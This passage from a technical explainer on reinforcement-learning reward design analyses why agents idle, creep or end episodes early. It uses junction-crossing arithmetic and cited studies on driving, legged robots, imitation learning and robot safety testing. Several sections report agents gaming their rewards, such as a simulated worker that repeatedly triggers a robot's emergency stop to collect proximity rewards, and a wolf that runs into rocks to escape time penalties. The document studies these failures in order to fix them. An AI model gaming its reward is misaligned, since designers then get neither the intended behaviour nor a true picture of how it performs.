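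A crash still matters to a good driver because it ends the episode. A car that would have completed the remaining 80% of its route loses up to 81 points by crashing, while a beginner that would have completed only another 2% loses 3. The effective penalty therefore grows with skill, even if the designer leaves the nominal penalty unchanged. This partly answers Knox and colleagues' complaint that a penalty mild enough for a beginner becomes too mild later in training.

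The reward fails the audit, though, because it ranks a car that crashes halfway (49 points) above a parked car (0 points), as seven of the nine audited rewards do. If half of the route lies beyond a junction, and a car that gets across will complete it, crossing beats waiting forever at any success rate above 2%. With only 0.2% of the route left, or 2 metres of a kilometre, crossing is better only if the success rate is above 83.3%. Idling could therefore still be optimal at a dangerous spot just before the destination.

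#### Results

The researchers compared the new reward with Roach, a popular driving reward that adds together rewards for speed, position and orientation. Some agents trained with Roach waited at green lights. Many of them eventually stopped waiting, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to catch the next red one. The researchers used the same learning algorithm with both rewards, and the table gives the average driving score, out of 100, over five training runs. The *mini-batch size* is the number of recorded steps used for each update.

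| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the agent trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes. This earned it good position and orientation rewards, although it lost some of the speed reward. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. The agent seems to have been stuck in a local optimum, because the same reward produced much better drivers with the smaller mini-batch. The researchers hypothesize that larger mini-batches reduce the randomness that might otherwise help an agent escape.

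The simple reward was clearly worse with the smaller mini-batch. With each reward at its best setting, the simple reward led by only 4 points, and the Roach runs varied by about 7. Its main advantage is that it works with large mini-batches, which make it practical to train on far more driving. A version trained on 300 million steps, instead of 10 million, scored 64. The next table compares this version with other systems on 36 simulated routes with dangerous situations.

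| System | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Route-completion reward | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitates PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Added rewards | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Added rewards | 7 | 39% |

CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach reflects extra training and better settings as well as the reward. PDM-Lite had the advantage of receiving information about coming situations that a real car would not have. PDM-Lite averaged 12.5 km/h, compared with 16.4 km/h for CaRL, and had about 4.5 times as many infractions for driving below the minimum speed. CaRL left 18% of the route unfinished on average, but the two main failures the researchers describe are missed highway exits and collisions from behind, not waiting.

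They also trained the system on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car has already arrived. A car that had finished its route would have had no more reward to earn, so they added a survival bonus at every step. A parked car also collects this bonus, the same incentive that kept some walking robots standing still. The cars evidently drove anyway, scoring 94.4 out of 100 for route completion in replayed traffic and 91.3 when the other cars reacted to them.

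## Charges for waiting, stuck rules and staged penalties

If an agent idles because waiting loses too little, the direct remedy is to charge more for it. A designer can raise the step cost or add a *time-out penalty*, a single deduction when an episode reaches the time limit. At the junction, a time-out penalty of P lowers the return from waiting to −1 − P and leaves the return from crossing alone, so the indifference point becomes

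(9.2 − P) / 11

A penalty of 5 for reaching the time limit lowers the chance of success a car needs for entering the traffic to match waiting, from 83.6% to 38.2%. A penalty of 10 lowers the return from waiting to −11.00. A crash returns −10.20, so even a car that always crashes would score higher by entering the traffic.

A higher step cost can lower the indifference point by the same amount, but it affects the rest of the episode differently. The last column of the table applies to a car that has waited until step 80, its last chance to cross in time.

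| Charge | Waiting earns | Indifference point at the start | Indifference point at step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 0.01, as given | −1.00 | 83.6% | 90.9% |
| Step cost of 0.05 | −5.00 | 54.5% | 90.9% |
| Step cost of 0.0725 | −7.25 | 38.2% | 90.9% |
| Time-out penalty of 5 | −6.00 | 38.2% | 45.5% |
| Time-out penalty of 10 | −11.00 | None, a crash is better | 0% |

The higher step cost discourages waiting for a gap. At 0.0725 per step, a wait of 40 steps loses 2.90, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe crossing by at least 26 percentage points. With the time-out penalty, the same wait loses only 0.40, so an improvement of less than 4 points is enough to justify it. But the time-out penalty can make the car rush at the deadline. At step 80, the car should accept any gap that offers at least a 45.5% chance of crossing safely, while under a step cost alone it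 should wait for the time-out unless its chance is above 90.9%.

Both charges get the car moving by raising the crash risk at which crossing still scores better than waiting. At an indifference point of 38.2%, crossing is worthwhile even for a car that crashes in six out of ten attempts. With a step cost above 0.125, or with the larger time-out penalty, even a guaranteed crash scores better than waiting.

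Discounting weakens a time-out penalty because the penalty arrives late. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 5 lowers the indifference point only to 65.6%, and the penalty would have to exceed 21 to make a guaranteed crash better than waiting. The penalty also makes the time limit part of the task, so the code should treat a time-out as a termination and give the agent the remaining time as input.

### Charges that come too late or never arrive

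Discounting can also encourage an agent to delay work it will eventually do. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot had a fixed time to reach a target. It received its main reward at the end of the episode and small penalties throughout, with larger ones while it walked. Postponing the walk reduced the discounted total of those penalties. At γ = 0.99, for instance, a penalty 100 steps later counts for 37% as much.

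The researchers wanted the robot to use all of the time for the trip or to wait at the target, so they added a "stalling penalty". This is more selective than a step cost because it penalizes waiting in the wrong place but lets a robot that arrives early rest at the target.

A charge for waiting also has to reach the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues examined a reward for driving on crowded streets that deducts 0.1 at every step, so a car that stays parked until the 1,200-step limit loses 120 points. But the training code discarded every episode that reached the limit, so the agent never learned from that loss. Knox and colleagues describe the agent's estimates as "somewhat optimistic".

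The crowd and tennis simulations described earlier give only mixed evidence that penalties for not finishing work.

### Agents that end the episode to stop paying

An agent receives no rewards or penalties after an episode ends, so its total reward from that point is zero. Ending the episode is therefore better than continuing for an agent that expects only losses, and worse for one that expects gains. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the general result that idealized agents seek their own termination if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive.

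ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes a simple game in which a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second without a catch. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf had become worse at hunting and had learned to kill itself by running into a rock.

Hitting a rock loses the same number of points as ten seconds of chasing without a catch. Assuming, for illustration, that a hunt lasts 20 seconds, one that succeeds with probability q returns 10q − 2 points on average. Hitting the rock is then better only when q is below 10%, so a competent wolf should clearly hunt. One of the game's designers blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep. This is consistent with the wolf having got stuck on a poor strategy during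 learning, although the newsletter relies on a press article and doesn't give the results of individual runs.

The wolf accepted the penalty for failure to avoid the penalty for time, whereas the parked car does the reverse. A designer who raises the per-step penalty to stop an agent from idling can therefore lead it to choose failure instead.

#### How the sign of the reward changes the length of an episode

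Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied both effects in agents that learn by imitating an expert. In this method, a second network called the *discriminator* learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. It gives each step a score D between 0 and 1, and the agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. Two formulas are common:

- −log(1 − D), which is never negative
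- log(D), which is never positive

Under the first formula, an agent can earn more by staying near the expert's path than by finishing the task. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes to the second state and back to the first before following the expert's route. Their approximate rewards are 0.3 for the expert's first step, 0.477 for its last step and 0 for stepping back. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 0.77 and the loop earns 1.06. The direct route earns more only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

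*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency "survival bias". It can make the agent loop or move only slightly, which can look like creeping. Under the second formula, every step loses points, so the agent can gain by ending the episode early, even in a task where the expert would have kept going.

Two experiments support this explanation. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the one-legged Hopper robot a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every step, so the first formula became a constant bonus for staying up. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score. In tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

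One remedy is to learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of assuming it is zero. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the discriminator can learn to reward having finished there. With this change, the agent successfully imitated human demonstrations of the block tasks. The method needs an expert to imitate, which the designer of an ordinary reward may not have.

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) handles the same problem without an expert by assigning a deliberately low value to the end of an episode. In its simulations, this worked across reward designs, while the usual value of zero badly harmed learning under some of them. But if an agent idles to avoid crashes, making every ending look worse could strengthen the habit.

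### Ending the episode when the agent is stuck

A *stuck rule* ends an episode early if the agent has made no progress for a set time. This saves the computing time needed to keep recording an idle agent. Whether it also discourages idling depends on the rewards or penalties the agent would have received in the rest of the episode.

If the junction simulation ends the episode when a car has not moved for 30 steps, idling loses 0.30 instead of 1.00, and the indifference point rises from 83.6% to 90.0%. The rule makes idling more attractive because the car avoids 70 steps of charges. Deducting 0.70 when the rule ends an episode would restore the original incentive, and deducting 5 would lower the indifference point to 44.5%.

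A stuck rule works without a deduction if continuing would have earned reward. A walking robot that stands still to collect a survival bonus of 5 per step gets 5,000 points in 1,000 steps, but only 250 if the rule ends the episode after 50. In one reward design that Knox and colleagues audited, for a racing game, the reward grows with speed and the episode ends when the car stops making progress, so a car that stops gives up the reward it could have earned by driving on.

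*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows both effects in one small task. A simulated pendulum had to balance upright, and the penalty at each step was the square of its angle plus the square of the force applied. The controller had a single adjustable number, so the researchers could plot the average penalty for every possible setting.

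The plot had two low points. At the better one, the controller balanced the pendulum. At the other, it saved effort by doing almost nothing and letting the pendulum hang. A larger weight on effort made hanging relatively more attractive. The researchers then ended each episode if the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. This removed the low point for hanging but created another, where the controller pushed the pendulum over to end the episode and stop the costs.

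Three changes can keep an agent from ending an episode early to escape the cost of each step: a penalty for ending it, a bonus for every step before the end, or a reward between 0 and 1 in place of each cost. The last two suit balancing tasks, where the agent's only goal is to stay upright. But if a car has to cross a junction, a positive reward at every step would also reward it for waiting.

#### Choosing the threshold

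The waiting threshold has to be long enough to allow useful waits and short enough for the rule to have an effect. At the junction, 30 steps is 6 seconds, and a car in heavy traffic could reasonably wait longer than that for a gap. A threshold of 95 steps would change almost nothing.

A rule against getting stuck can also miss a car that moves too slowly. Another audited driving reward deducts 1 point and ends the episode when the car's speed is zero, unless the car is behind an obstacle or at a red light. The exceptions allow ordinary stops in traffic, but a creeping car never triggers the rule. The car from the earlier example, which needed 1.2 metres per second to reach a junction 60 metres away in time, could drive at 1.1 metres per second and run out of time without being penalised under this rule.

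A rule based on progress can catch that car. If the rule required 12 metres of progress in every 10 seconds of the approach, a car that satisfied it would arrive by the deadline. The designer would have to suspend the rule at the line, where waiting can be sensible. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to make a sequence of contacts with the ground or an object, ends an episode if the robot has not moved on to the next stage within 8 seconds. The episode therefore still ends if the robot only shuffles its feet. The Atari rule described earlier is weaker, because an agent can keep resetting it.

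#### The worker who kept stopping the robot

An agent may keep adapting its behavior to a stuck rule. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues found this in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), when they tested a mobile factory robot in simulation. Their learning agent controlled a simulated human worker and had to expose flaws by provoking collisions with the robot. Each attempt ended when a dangerous collision occurred, the robot reached its goal, or 30 seconds passed.

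The agent's reward at each step depended on risk. It received between 100 and 200 points for a collision, depending on the speeds of the worker and robot. If the robot was moving without touching the worker, the reward was e^(−d), where d is the distance between them in metres, so it was at most 1. The agent received no reward for any other step.

The agent often avoided the collision it was supposed to find. It walked the worker in front of the robot, which triggered an emergency stop, then moved the worker away so that the robot would restart. It kept doing this until the time limit in order to collect the small rewards for being close.

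An agent that stays 1 metre away earns 0.37 per step, so it needs about 270 steps to earn as much as it would from even the mildest collision. Waiting out the full 30 seconds could therefore earn more than a collision only if the agent took more than nine steps per second. With fewer, the agent was stuck in a habit that earned less than success would have.

In some cases this behavior stalled the simulations completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended the attempt if the worker stayed in the robot's laser-scanner zone for too long without a collision. This reduced the problem but did not remove it, possibly because the rule measured time in the zone and the agent repeatedly stepped out of it as part of its routine.

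They then changed the reward so that the agent received nothing until the last step, when it got the highest risk score of the attempt. Repeating a medium risk no longer increased the reward, and they found no reward hacking in those runs. The table compares the two rewards.

| Measure | Sum of risk scores | Highest risk score |
|---|---|---|
| More collisions than random testing | 19 of 27 configurations | 24 of 27 configurations |
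| Average computing time per run | 57 hours | 34 hours |

The times are averages over the nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting. Runs with the new reward were faster in all nine, by 19% to 61%. Both versions had the same limit of 20,000 attempts per run, so the shorter times suggest that attempts were ending sooner.

The better result comes from rewarding what the testers wanted, which was one serious failure. Taking the maximum wouldn't suit a task where time or repeated harm matters, and a reward that arrives only at the end can be harder to learn from. Huck and colleagues also stress that they tested only one robot system.

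### Starting with a light penalty

Staged training varies the penalties during training but leaves the final reward unchanged. Knox and colleagues suggested raising the crash penalty gradually in this way, but did not test it. Once the penalty reaches its true value, which should reflect acceptable risk on real roads, the best policy is the same as under the true reward.

The junction shows how fast the penalty can rise. For a car that succeeds with probability p, crossing beats waiting as long as the crash penalty is below

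(p + 0.8) / (1 − p)

| Success rate | Largest crash penalty before waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 17 |
| 95% | 35 |
| 99% | 179 |
| 99.9% | 1,799 |

A beginner that succeeds half the time would keep practising with a penalty of 1 or 2, but not with the original 10. If the designer raises the penalty faster than the car improves, the car goes back to waiting. If the true penalty is too high for even the car's best possible driving to be worthwhile, staging only delays when waiting becomes the better choice.

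#### Robots that stood still until the penalties came later

The best evidence comes from walking robots, which are penalized mostly for effort and rough movement. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Low penalties on joint force and speed led to unnatural movement, and high penalties made the robot stand still. They explain that standing still was already a good local optimum when movement was heavily penalized.

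Their solution was to multiply the penalties by a factor k that starts at 0.3 and approaches 1. After each round of training, the new factor is

k^0.997

This gives a penalty weight of 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The reward for the main goal, such as following a commanded speed, keeps its full weight throughout. Hwangbo and colleagues chose the starting value to keep the robot from standing still, and say a designer can tune it by watching the first hundred rounds. The real robot then followed joystick commands for five minutes without a failure and beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%.

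*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same difficulty with another four-legged robot. The agent could ignore the reward for following commands and stand still, because standing kept several penalties low at once. The researchers raised the weight of the penalties from zero to one during training.

These accounts give the same cause and fix, but they are observations from engineering work. Stronger evidence would come from comparing matched training runs that apply the full penalty from the start with runs that build up to the same penalty gradually. The comparison would also show how often a fixed penalty leaves a robot standing still.

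An agent can sometimes outgrow early caution even when the penalty stays fixed. In *BXRL* (2026), an agent learned to drive on a simulated highway under a reward dominated by the collision penalty. During the first million steps, it learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane. By four million steps it was surviving 85% of the time, and after that it learned to speed up, perhaps because driving slowly on a highway had still given it practice that a parked car would not get.

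#### Matching the penalty to the agent's skill

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to whether the agent is keeping up. *GeCCo* ties some of its penalties to a difficulty level, starting from zero. The level rises when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than 5. If the robot began to stand still, it would complete no stages, so its level would drop and the penalties that scale with it should become milder. This gives the robot a way to stop idling that it wouldn't have under a schedule that never eases penalties.

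*Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a similar system that estimates the robot's ability and adjusts the terrain to match. Early in training, the system tolerates collisions and violent joint movements to encourage exploration, then gradually increases the penalties for both. This is closer to what Knox and colleagues suggest, because it stages the penalty for collisions as well as the one for effort.

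Staged training can also encourage caution first and boldness later. In *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024), a drone first trained with a reward that kept it from accelerating for immediate gain. A second stage restored the plain reward for speed, which encouraged more aggressive flight. The researchers report that the drone learned efficiently this way. They were addressing recklessness rather than idling, so the result supports staging in general more than it supports light penalties as a cure for idling.

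### Hard limits on accidents

Another approach, *constrained* reinforcement learning, replaces the crash penalty with a limit on how often the agent may crash. The agent looks for the highest return among the policies that respect the limit, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many points a crash is worth. But a car parked safely outside the junction never crashes, so it satisfies every such limit, including zero.

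Suppose the junction car may crash in at most 1% of its episodes and loses no points for a crash. An attempt now returns p − 0.20 on average, which always beats the −1.00 for waiting, so the car should attempt as many crossings as the limit allows. That share is

0.01 / (1 − p)

or all episodes if the result is above 1. A car that succeeds half of the time may attempt a crossing in 2% of its episodes and has to wait in the other 98%. At a 95% success rate it may attempt 20%, and from 99% upwards it can always go. The waiting is the correct answer to the limit, but it also starves a beginner of practice.

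A common way to enforce the limit is a crash penalty that adjusts itself. The penalty rises when the crash rate is above the limit and falls when it is below, in proportion to the difference. With a 1% limit, a beginner that crashes in 50% of its episodes is 49 percentage points over, while a parked car is only 1 point under. It therefore takes 49 updates of waiting to undo one update at the beginner's crash rate. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one eventually becomes low enough for the car to try driving again, but a few early crashes could keep it parked for a long time.

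The closest measured result is from a safety module that Leng and colleagues tested. In about three in ten of the left-turn crashes it prevented, the driver froze instead. Because the module corrects the driver's actions from outside, the result doesn't show how often constrained training itself makes an agent overcautious.

A designer can also require a minimum success rate, such as reaching the far side in 90% of episodes, so that parking breaks a rule too. An agent may find it impossible to meet both requirements, particularly early in training, but the failure at least becomes visible.

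### Which fix suits which kind of idling

If the reward ranks waiting above acting, a fix has to change which policy is best. Changing how the agent learns may be enough when acting would earn more reward but the agent got stuck on waiting during training.

| Fix | What it changes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Higher step cost | The best policy | The agent crashes or quits to stop paying, and useful waits become expensive |
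| Time-out penalty | The best policy | The agent takes bad risks near the deadline, or discounting makes the penalty too weak |
| Stuck rule without a charge | The best policy, if the remaining steps would have earned or lost reward | Idling becomes cheaper when each step has a cost |
| Stuck rule with a charge | The best policy | The rule punishes sensible waits or misses creeping |
| Highest score instead of the sum | The best policy | The reward ignores time and repeated harm |
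| Potential-based shaping | Only the learning | It can't help if waiting is the best policy |
| Staged penalties | Only the learning, once the full penalty applies | The penalty rises faster than the agent's skill |
| Hard limit on accidents | The best policy | Standing still satisfies the limit |
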